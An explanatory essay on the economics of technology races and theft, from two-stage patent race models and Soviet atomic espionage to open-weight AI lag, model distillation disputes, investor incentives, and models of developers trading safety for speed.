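*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models a race between two firms for one prize. The race has two equally difficult stages, which one can think of as research and development, and a firm must finish the first before starting the second. The first-stage result earns nothing by itself. Each firm knows which stage its rival has reached and can change its effort at any time.

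Such a race can be solved backwards, starting from the point where both firms are in the second stage and an ordinary winner-take-all race remains. With the figures from the earlier two-rival race (a prize of 1 for the winner and nothing for the loser, a cost of x²/2 a year for a success rate of x, and a 10% discount rate), each firm then has a success rate of 0.70 and a position worth 0.304. A firm one stage behind would reach that position if it caught up.

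Let V be the value of being one stage ahead and U the value of being one stage behind, with success rates x and y. Then

0.1V = x(1 − V) + y(0.304 − V) − x²/2

0.1U = y(0.304 − U) − xU − y²/2

The middle term in each equation is a firm's loss if its rival finishes a stage first. Each firm's best success rate equals what it would gain by finishing its own stage, so x = 1 − V and y = 0.304 − U. The same method gives the value at the start.

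| Position | Firm's success rate | Value of the race to it |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the first stage | 0.35 | 0.180 |
| One stage ahead | 0.47 | 0.531 |
| One stage behind | 0.25 | 0.055 |
| Both in the second stage | 0.70 | 0.304 |

Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both work harder once the follower catches up. Being level gives the former leader more to lose and the former follower more to win, and each firm also raises its effort in response to the other's increase.

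They could not prove what happens when one firm first pulls ahead. The leader is closer to the prize, which makes effort more worthwhile, but its rival may slow down, which removes some of the pressure. In their simulations where the follower stayed in the race, the leader usually sped up and the follower never did.

If the follower steals the first-stage result, the race moves from the middle rows of the table to the last one. The leader's success rate rises from 0.47 to 0.70 and the follower's from 0.25 to 0.70. The average time left until one of them wins falls from 1.6 years to 0.7.

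A theft can also bring back a rival that had given up. Suppose that keeping a laboratory open costs an extra 0.05 a year. Being level in the second stage is then worth 0.264, which is too little to justify the cost of getting there, so a firm that falls behind quits. The leader continues alone with a success rate of 0.46 and takes 2.2 years on average to finish. If the firm that quit could steal the first-stage result, it would rejoin the race, each firm would have a success rate of 0.74, and the average time left would be about eight months.

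Races with more stages follow a similar pattern. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. The follower's loss of effort, which economists call discouragement, is stronger when progress involves no luck. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), which modeled a race without luck, found that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) described races in which firms compete vigorously while nearly even, but drop out if a rival pulls far enough ahead. In such races, a theft should matter a great deal if it makes the firms nearly level, but may change little if it leaves the thief far behind.

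### Laggards who try harder

Competitors in some well-known races were not discouraged. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives the example of the human genome. The company Celera Genomics was the underdog when it challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, but it completed a draft in 2000, ahead of the project. The project had sped up its own work in response to the challenge.

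In Doraszelski's model, each firm builds up a stock of knowledge instead of passing through separate stages of research, and its chance of success depends on both its current effort and this stock. A firm that knows a lot can spend less, because its past work keeps giving it a chance of success. When the chance of success rises in proportion to knowledge, the follower always spends more than the leader. In one example, one firm starts with a large stock and the other with none. The second firm would have only a 14% chance of winning if the race ended at once, but because it works harder throughout, its overall chance is about 28%. The leader eases off because it loses only a modest part of its advantage by doing so.

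The result weakens when each piece of knowledge makes the next one more useful. A follower then tends to spend less than the leader until it knows enough for a serious attempt to be worthwhile.

In Doraszelski's model, by contrast, stolen knowledge makes the thief's own spending less necessary, so in the simple case the thief cuts back. The victim spends more if it already knows a lot and less if it doesn't. The effect of a theft therefore depends on what the thief takes. Stealing a result that a firm must have before it can begin the next stage should make the thief work harder, as in Grossman and Shapiro's model, while stealing knowledge that merely improves its odds may let it cut back. Doraszelski accepts that if past knowledge were useless without current effort, the leader would have more reason to keep working, and the results would move closer to those of the multistage models.

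The evidence slightly favors the view that firms compete harder after falling behind. Doraszelski cites studies by Khanna on high-end computers and by Lerner on disk drives, in which firms that had fallen behind tried to catch up or were more likely to innovate, but he calls research on the subject sparse. Zizzo (2002) tested the model from Harris and Vickers's *Racing with uncertainty* in the laboratory and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind. Level competitors invested more near the end, as the model predicts, but this may not have been a response to the rival, because participants generally invested more as they progressed.

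### Expecting a theft and experiencing one

These results concern a theft that has already happened, but a firm that expects one may behave differently from the start. Suppose that, in the two-stage race, whoever finishes the first stage faces a constant risk that the result leaks to its rival. Nothing leaks in the second stage, and the winner still takes the whole prize.

| Leak rate | Each firm's success rate at the start | Leader's rate | Follower's rate | Each firm's rate once level | Average length of the race (years) |
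|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| Leaks at once | 0.11 | – | – | 0.70 | 5.1 |

As in the hospital example, expected theft weakens the effort to get ahead and makes the leader hurry. Here the follower also reduces its effort, because it may get the result through theft. An actual theft then raises both firms to 0.70, whatever they expected.

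With these figures, moderate leakage makes almost no difference to the length of the whole race, because the slower start and the faster finish cancel out. The race speeds up after a theft, so looking only at that part would wrongly suggest that leakage shortens races. If the first-stage result always leaks at once, the race takes about two-thirds longer.

A leader could also sell its result. In the example without leaks, a follower that caught up would gain 0.249 and the leader would lose 0.227, so both would benefit from a sale at any price in between. Grossman and Shapiro noted that the prospect of a sale could speed up or slow down the first stage, depending on how the firms split the gain. A theft is like a sale at a price of zero, so the prospect of one can only make winning the first stage less attractive.

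All this assumes that the leader notices the theft. A leader that doesn't notice still believes its rival is a stage behind and keeps working at 0.47. The thief's best response is to work at 0.64, which gives it a 58% chance of winning. Fudenberg and colleagues described a milder version of this problem, in which the leader sees the follower's progress only after a delay, so the follower can catch up before the leader can respond.

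### When firms can copy every stage

The thief in these examples takes one result from one victim, but firms can also copy from each other throughout a race. *Patents, Imitation and Licensing In an Asymmetric Dynamic R&D Race* (Fershtman and Markovich, 2006) simulates a six-stage race between firms with different strengths. In one example, one firm has the advantage in the first three stages and the other in the last three. Each pays five times as much per unit of research in its weak stages.

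| What a rival can copy, for free | Total research spending | Periods until the first sale | Combined value to the firms | Gain to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because of a permanent patent | 1,202 | 6.7 | 1,383 | 1,293 |
| The finished product only | 302 | 9.3 | 1,570 | 1,872 |
| Every stage | 189 | 7.9 | 1,902 | 2,091 |

If neither firm can copy the other, both pay for all six stages, including those they are bad at. If they can copy every stage, each does only the stages it is good at and copies the rest. They then spend less than a sixth as much as they would without copying and finish only about a period later. If they can copy only the finished product, the second firm does no research and waits for the first, which has to pay for its weak stages too. Copying in the middle of a race can therefore delay the invention less than copying at the end.

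This depends on how much the firms earn when both sell the product. In the table, each earns 44% of a monopolist's profit. If each earned only 10%, copying every stage would lengthen the race to 10.5 periods and reduce the firms' combined value to 292, while copying the finished product would lengthen it to 20.9 periods and reduce their combined value to 100. If the prize is small enough, free copying ends research. The model also lets both sides copy, whereas a one-sided theft gives the victim nothing in return.

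Aghion, Harris, Howitt and colleagues (2001), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, modelled firms that keep improving a product forever, where a laggard must match the leader's technology before overtaking it. In their model, a little imitation almost always speeds up progress, because it puts firms level more often, and level firms try hardest to get ahead. Too much imitation slows progress, because a new lead doesn't last long enough to be worth much. Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues (2005) found a similar pattern for competition in general, with British industries innovating most when competition was moderate.

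### Does falling behind make people take more risks?

In these models, a laggard can only choose how hard to work, but in practice it might also cut corners. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where people recruited online played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the payments from each round. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or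 90%, depending on the group.

At the highest level of risk, always choosing Unsafe was a poor plan against a careful rival. In a nine-round game, a player who did so would earn about 122 tokens but have only a 10% chance of keeping them, so would get about 12 on average. Two players who always chose Safe would get 59 each.

The researchers recruited 471 people and based their main analysis on 338 of them, in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, but it did not. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

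The strongest pattern was that players copied each other. After controlling for a player's own last choice and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, with a p-value of 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was the opposite. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers looked at position only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against interpreting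 the patterns as causal.

Players in this experiment could not steal technology, and an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. If laggards do take more risks, a theft should make the thief more careful because it closes the gap, though it might make the former leader less careful. Players also copied each other's choices, which suggests that one side's rush may spread to the other whoever is ahead.

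### What Soviet spies took, and what they could not take

The Soviet Union stole atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The most valuable item was the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core to start a chain reaction. Two physicists on the project, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, supplied the design separately, which reassured Soviet leaders that it was not a trick. They also supplied methods for separating uranium. Other spies provided plans of an American plant, data on a Canadian reactor and a few tiny samples.

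The American government released some information about the bomb deliberately. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. The report left out important details, but Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of the problems they had to solve.

Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union had to build its own reactors and chemical plants to produce the nuclear material, which had taken most of the work of the Manhattan Project. It also lacked good uranium ore, because the Western allies had tried to buy up the world's supply. Its poor ore made it slow and expensive to separate enough uranium for the simplest kind of bomb, but was good enough for making plutonium. The stolen design worked with plutonium, unlike the simplest one, so it helped the Soviet Union get around the shortage. Even so, the first Soviet reactor for producing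 plutonium did not start until 1948, about three years after the spies had delivered the design.

The first Soviet atomic test took place on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American one. The historian David Holloway wrote that the best estimates put a Soviet bomb at 1951 or 1952 without spying. On that estimate, the theft shortened the American monopoly from roughly six or seven years to four. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that it removed a great deal of uncertainty. A saving of two to three years seems plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but this can't be tested. Holloway also stresses that Soviet physicists had the absorptive capacity to use what the spies sent.

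The stolen material did not make the Soviet Union hurry during the war, and Holloway thinks its leaders paid too little attention to it. Stalin ordered an all-out effort only in August 1945, after the United States had used the bomb. In the two-stage model, a laggard has no reason to continue once its rival wins the prize. But an atomic bomb was worth having even for the country that came second, and arguably worth more once an enemy had one.

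### How long Americans thought they had

American estimates of how long the nuclear monopoly would last varied widely. In 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, warned the government that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said after the war that it could take as many as twenty. In July 1949, less than two months before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible one.

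American weapons work sped up after the Soviet test. In October 1949, President Truman approved a large expansion of the plants that made nuclear material. Research on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, had been a low priority before the test. A committee of scientists advised against a crash programme that autumn, but on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the weapon would continue. Within days the public learned that Fuchs had confessed to spying. Military leaders pressed for an all-out effort, and in March Truman approved plans to produce the weapon. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

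This is the response Grossman and Shapiro's model predicts when a follower draws level, but other causes contributed. Officials had started planning the plant expansion before the Soviet test. The American stockpile had already begun to grow quickly, from about 50 weapons in 1948 to about 170 in 1949, mostly because of earlier decisions. It reached about 300 in 1950 and 840 in 1952, but by then the Korean War had given the United States another reason to build more weapons.

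The theft may have contributed to the Korean War. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that his own bomb would deter the United States from intervening. He had other reasons too, including the Communist victory in China in 1949. If the bomb did influence him, the theft made him more willing to support the invasion, even if it saved the Soviet program only two years or only reduced its uncertainty.

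The Soviet test, rather than the theft behind it, prompted the first American decisions. A Soviet bomb built without spies would probably have led to a similar response a few years later. The case is good evidence that a rival with a stolen design can still need years of industrial work, and that a leader can misjudge its lead by years. It shows little about how a leader behaves when it expects a theft, because most American officials did not know how much the spies had taken, and many planned as if they had more time than they did.

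## How fast do the gains from frontier AI models leak, and why do developers still invest?

American officials could only guess how long their nuclear monopoly would last, but an AI developer's lead is easier to measure because researchers can give the same tests to its models and its rivals' models. The clearest figures are for how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, lag behind closed models, whose developers keep them private. The lag is the time between the release of an open-weight model and the earlier release of the first closed model to score as well.

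The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6 on an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The best closed models had improved since November, and three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and also distinguishes how long open-weight models take to match a closed model from how far they trail the best one. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60.

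The table gives recent measurements. Several come from *Open-weight models*, a page of Epoch AI's findings. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cybersecurity.

| Source | Who trails whom, and in what | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed models, general ability | October 2025 | 3 months |
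| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese behind American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| AISI | Open-weight behind closed models, cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open-weight behind closed models, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
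| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures show no clear trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the general gap as widening slightly, while AISI found a narrowing gap in cybersecurity. Epoch's later cybersecurity figure comes from different tests and a newer model, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University put the Chinese lag at about half a year.

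These lags measure lead time rather than leakage, because we can't tell from a test score whether a rival caught up by copying or through its own research. The lags also run from public release, so a developer that first used its model internally had a longer lead than the figures suggest. Rivals may also look closer than they are if they train their models to do well on familiar tests.

### What developers allege and what anyone has admitted

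In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) lists 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations.

These are claims by companies that compete with the accused. Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, calls them contested in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* and notes that no court has ruled on them. He adds that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train its later model, Kimi K3. The plainest admission came from an American, Elon Musk, who testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies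 generally do this to one another.

The accusations concern distillation, which trains a model on the answers another model gives to users, not the theft of weights. Lohn thinks China has growing reasons to steal the weights. The best models now help with hacking, and Anthropic has offered one of its strongest, Mythos, only to selected partners, so a government that wants to know what Mythos can do may have to steal it. These sources describe only motives and fears about weight theft, but they include specific allegations of distillation and one admission.

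Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models even though it had by far the fewest exchanges. He wants an American government institute to study whether distillation greatly improves leading models or mostly helps smaller ones.

The US government has begun to respond before the question is settled. In April 2026, a White House memorandum warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities to distill American models, although the White House science director also called legitimate distillation a vital part of creating open models. The same month, a House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions. Lohn doubted that the bill would deter such theft. In July, Nvidia and many other American technology companies signed an open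 letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models.

Existing law gives AI developers little protection against distillation, less than a patent gives a drug company. Sokhansanj argues that copyright doesn't cover a model's answers and that trade secret law hardly fits information that any customer can obtain. The best legal case is against distillers who use false identities to get around a ban. Lohn considers it uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or espionage prohibit distillation.

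### What a copier still lacks

A company that has a copy of a strong model still needs many chips to offer it to customers. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity. American export controls make chips scarcer in China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper adds that distillation itself requires a minimum amount of computing power.

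Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this argument. The chip shortage slows copiers but does not stop them, because firms get around the controls, as Anthropic also describes. Prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to restrict such remote use, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

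Taboga argues that customers mostly buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. The developer of a coding assistant, for instance, also supplies the software that lets the model read a company's files, run programs and recover when something fails. Banks and hospitals want a supplier that keeps records and accepts legal liability, which they don't get by downloading the weights. Developers can also train on their customers' questions, corrections and complaints, which a copier does not have at first.

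These advantages can wear away. A start-up called Lindy reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Distillation may also let competitors capture some of the value of usage data, so Taboga regards the durability of that advantage as an open question.

He is more confident that distillation copies long tasks poorly. A model that learns by imitation sees the situations its teacher got into. When it makes a mistake of its own, it ends up in a situation the teacher never met, with no example to follow. If the chance of straying from the teacher's path is ε at each step, and each step is independent of the others, the chance of straying at least once in T steps is

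1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10% in a task of 10 steps, 63% in 100 steps and 95% in 300. Developers train their own models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success on tasks the model attempts itself, so these models practice recovering from their own mistakes. Developers can also hide the intermediate reasoning that a copier would most want.

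The formula exaggerates the difficulty, since not every departure ruins a task. Sokhansanj also notes that distillers can use a stronger model to judge their own model's attempts, which would give the copy some of the practice that imitation lacks. Kimi K3 came second among the models compared on a test of long business projects, so Moonshot either relied little on copying or added enough training of its own to make up for the weakness. Stolen weights wouldn't have this weakness, because the thief gets the model that learned to recover.

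### How a leader can respond to distillation

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyzes a market in which a rival enters by distilling the leader's AI model. The leader's quality and price are fixed. The rival buys answers from the leader at the ordinary price, and each additional answer improves the rival's model by less. The rival's model never becomes as good as the leader's, however many answers it buys. The rival then sets its own price. Customers differ in how much they care about quality, and each buys whichever model gives them the best value, or neither.

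Suppose customers would pay anything from 0 to 100 for the leader's model, with every amount equally common, and the leader charges 30. A rival's copy with half the quality is worth half as much to each customer. The rival's best price per unit of quality is half the leader's, so it charges 7.5 for the copy. The table applies the economic model's formulas to a poor copy and a good one, taking the quality of each as given.

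| Quality of the copy, relative to the leader's model | Price of the copy | Share buying from the leader | Share buying the copy | Leader's sales per potential customer | Customers' average gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | – | 70% | – | 21 | 24.5 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 55% | 30% | 16.5 | 25.6 |
| 80% | 12 | 10% | 75% | 3 | 29 |

Half of the poor copy's customers come from the leader and half weren't buying before, while the good copy takes most of the leader's customers. The table leaves out what the leader earns by selling answers to its copier.

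In Sen and colleagues' analysis, the rival copies more as the leader's price rises, up to a certain price. Above that price, it copies less, because it can attract customers with a cheap model of lower quality. Sen and colleagues also compare a rival that distills the leader's model with one that must pay more for training data elsewhere or settle for worse data. The distiller's model is always at least as good, so distillation can benefit customers while hurting the leader.

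If authorities can detect distillation, a large enough fine will stop it. Suppose a copy would earn 10, and authorities catch one copier in five and force it out of the market. Ignoring what the copier pays for the leader's answers, it expects to earn 8, so a fine with a one-in-five chance of being imposed must exceed 40 to deter it. If the fine stops copying, customers lose the cheaper model, and the leader can set its price without competition from a copier. The authority must also be able to collect the fine, which would be hard for the United States to do from a company in China.

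If nobody can detect distillation, the leader can release a smaller, cheaper model. In the example with the poor copy, the leader could offer the same quality for slightly less than 7.5 and win all the rival's customers, bringing in about 2.25 per potential customer. This is profitable if releasing the smaller model costs less than that. A rival that expects this copies less, so that the market it wins isn't worth taking over. If releasing a smaller model costs the leader almost nothing, the rival stays out, and customers can buy only the leader's original model at its original price. Anthropic and OpenAI already sell ranges of larger and smaller models, though they have other reasons to do so.

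This analysis takes the leader's model as given, so it can't show whether the prospect of copying would have discouraged the leader from building it.

### Why do investors pay for models that others can take?

Peter Jordan, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks governments almost certainly could steal a leading developer's models. If so, several governments would have the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) as soon as its developer did, and investors in AGI should expect little return. He was confused that OpenAI was nonetheless raising $40 billion in a single round with the explicit goal of building it.

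Spending has continued to grow while open-weight rivals have trailed the best closed models by only a few months. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the companies running the largest data centres had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital that year, up 77% on 2025. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

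Developers may invest partly because they can earn back their costs during a short lead. The hospital example suggests that this would be difficult, because a lead that lasts four months on average is worth 0.12 there, against 0.64 for one that nobody threatens. But the hospital company loses everything when its technology leaks, while an AI developer may keep some of its income. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to build and earns $400 million a month, after running costs, while it is the best available. Four months bring in $1.6 billion, less than the model cost to build. If the developer keeps a quarter of that monthly income for another eight months, it earns $2.4 billion in total and makes a profit.

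Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from many companies, suggest that leading developers keep customers despite strong free rivals. Taboga estimates usage in tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the share that went to closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23%. But total usage grew more than a hundredfold, so weekly usage of those models rose from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so these developers probably keep a larger share elsewhere. Growth in usage doesn't prove that they make a profit.

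Loyal customers also paid more. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. The later figures show how much of that loyalty can disappear within a year.

### What the markets made of two strong rivals

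Teece coined the term "complementary assets" for what a company needs besides an invention to profit from it, such as distribution and service. If these assets protect AI developers, a strong new rival should do the most damage to companies that have few of them. Taboga looked for this pattern in share prices around two Chinese model releases, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. For each release, he measured the change in closing price from the first to the last day of a short period.

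| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

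The market as a whole fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies suffered. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and put the cost of training its base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Estimates of GPT-4's training cost were around $79 million. Some analysts doubted DeepSeek's figures, but Taboga thinks investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. Cheaper models led people to use them far more, and Nvidia's later revenue suggests investors were wrong, at least over the next eighteen months.

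Kimi K3 came with no comparable claim. Its output cost $15 per million tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less. Investors probably saw it as one more supplier of an existing product. Shares fell most at Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese companies that depend on selling models. Shares in Alibaba, which also develops strong open-weight models but has many other businesses, hardly moved.

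Complementary assets would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Taboga did not try to separate the effects of the releases from those of other news. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and the second also included renewed conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet on the stock market, so their figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin. Kimi K3 is also weak evidence about theft, since nobody has established that Moonshot made it by copying.

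### Doubts about theft, and motives other than profit

Investors may also doubt that a theft would cost them much. A government that stole a model for its army or its spies might never offer it to the developer's customers. Lohn describes China's motives as mixed. Its government blocks American AI services, wants its own industry to succeed and has reason to fear that foreign models contain hidden instructions. He still warns that theft could help Chinese companies and undercut American ones. American customers might hesitate to buy a stolen model, but the developer could still lose sales elsewhere.

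Some of those funding frontier AI may not be seeking an ordinary return. Lohn thinks that American companies are racing to build the most capable AI regardless of cost, in the hope of an advantage that keeps growing. Even a small chance of such an advantage could be valuable enough to justify the spending if theft was likely. Jordan mentions philanthropy as another possible motive. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that founders may be unusually confident, although this explains why they ask for money better than why investors provide it.

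Jordan was equally puzzled by investment in open models, which their developers give away. One way to earn money from them is to sell access, as Moonshot does. By June 2026 its recurring revenue was about $300 million a year, and it was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a value of about $30 billion. That is a hundred times its revenue, so its investors must expect rapid growth. Nvidia also publishes models, and it sells more chips when people use them. Chinese developers can also draw on state investment funds and vouchers for computing power. In Lohn's view, China is competing for reach more than for the best model, and free models help it do that.

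### Why a free rival may not stop the next model

Whether a company should have entered the business is a separate question from whether it should build its next model. A free rival always reduces the company's profit, but it may leave the gain from improving the model unchanged. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (jessicata, 2024), a LessWrong post, shows this with a short calculation.

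Let f(x) be what a customer would pay per day for a model that cost x to train, if there were no alternative. When the best free model cost x and a developer's own model cost y, the developer can charge only the difference, f(y) − f(x). With n customers over m days, it earns nm[f(y) − f(x)], so a better free model reduces its earnings. A better model costing z would earn nm[f(z) − f(x)]. Upgrading therefore adds nm[f(z) − f(y)], which does not depend on x.

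Suppose that a customer values the developer's present model at $10 a day and a possible new one at $13.

| Daily value of the best free model | Earned per customer per day, present model | Earned per customer per day, new model | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | $10 | $13 | $3 |
| $6 | $4 | $7 | $3 |
| $9 | $1 | $4 | $3 |
| $11 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| $13 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A free model worth $9 cuts the developer's income by nine-tenths, yet the new model still adds $3. That gain shrinks only if the free model becomes better than the developer's current one, an exception jessicata notes. Developers who expect this to happen have less reason to build the next model.

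The calculation also treats the free model's progress as independent of the developer's own. If rivals copy each new model after four months, an upgrade adds $3 a day for only those four months, or about $360 per customer. Without copying, the gain would last as long as people used the model. Leakage can therefore make improvement less worthwhile even when the daily gain is unchanged, because the gain ends sooner.

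Even where the argument holds, it better explains why developers keep investing than why they enter the market. Suppose each model costs the equivalent of $2 per customer per day to build. If a free model is worth $9, a company that already has the $10 model should upgrade, because it would pay $2 to gain $3. An investor deciding whether to fund both models from the start would pay $4 a day to earn $4, leaving nothing for other costs. Developers may now keep investing partly because they can't recover their earlier spending, whether or not it was wise.

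The post assumes a single closed developer with identical customers. Two closed developers with equally good models would undercut each other until neither earned much, unless each specialised. The calculation also omits the incentive to improve that comes from competition between them, because a better model would win customers from the other closed developer as well as from the free model.

Commenters pointed out motives that work in the opposite direction. A developer that doesn't want to advance AI too quickly might aim to stay only slightly ahead of the best free model, so each improvement in that model would prompt it to improve its own. A company that wants to be known for the best open model would also respond if a rival released a better one.

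Governments may respond most strongly. One commenter imagined a government that had decided it was too far behind to catch up and was spending its money on other defences. When a strong open model appears, the government's researchers learn from it and come close to the leaders. Such a government cares little about the profit lost to free competition and may care a great deal about catching up. It now has a reason to spend heavily on a race it had abandoned, like the firm that rejoins a two-stage race after stealing the first-stage result.

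## What do models of the AI race predict when rivals share the gains?

The race models described so far include the cost of research but not the danger of hurrying. Models of AI races add the possibility of a catastrophe that would wipe out both the winner's and the loser's gains. In these models, how much a company would lose by coming second affects how much danger it accepts as well as how much it spends.

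### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains the version of this model in which every team knows how capable the others are.

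Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. If the winner's AI causes no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If it does cause a disaster, every team gets 0. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, is the gap between the winner's payoff (L) and the loser's payoff (F).

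The leader's capability advantage, Δ, limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then expect about s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e)s from losing. It gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to full safety if Δ is at least e.

Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2. If losers get nothing, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of a disaster is 80%. If losers get half as much as the winner, the chance falls to 60%. If they get 80% as much, the leader can take every precaution.

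Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much the teams know about one another. If e is 0.5 and capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the average risk is 23% with two teams and 45% with five.

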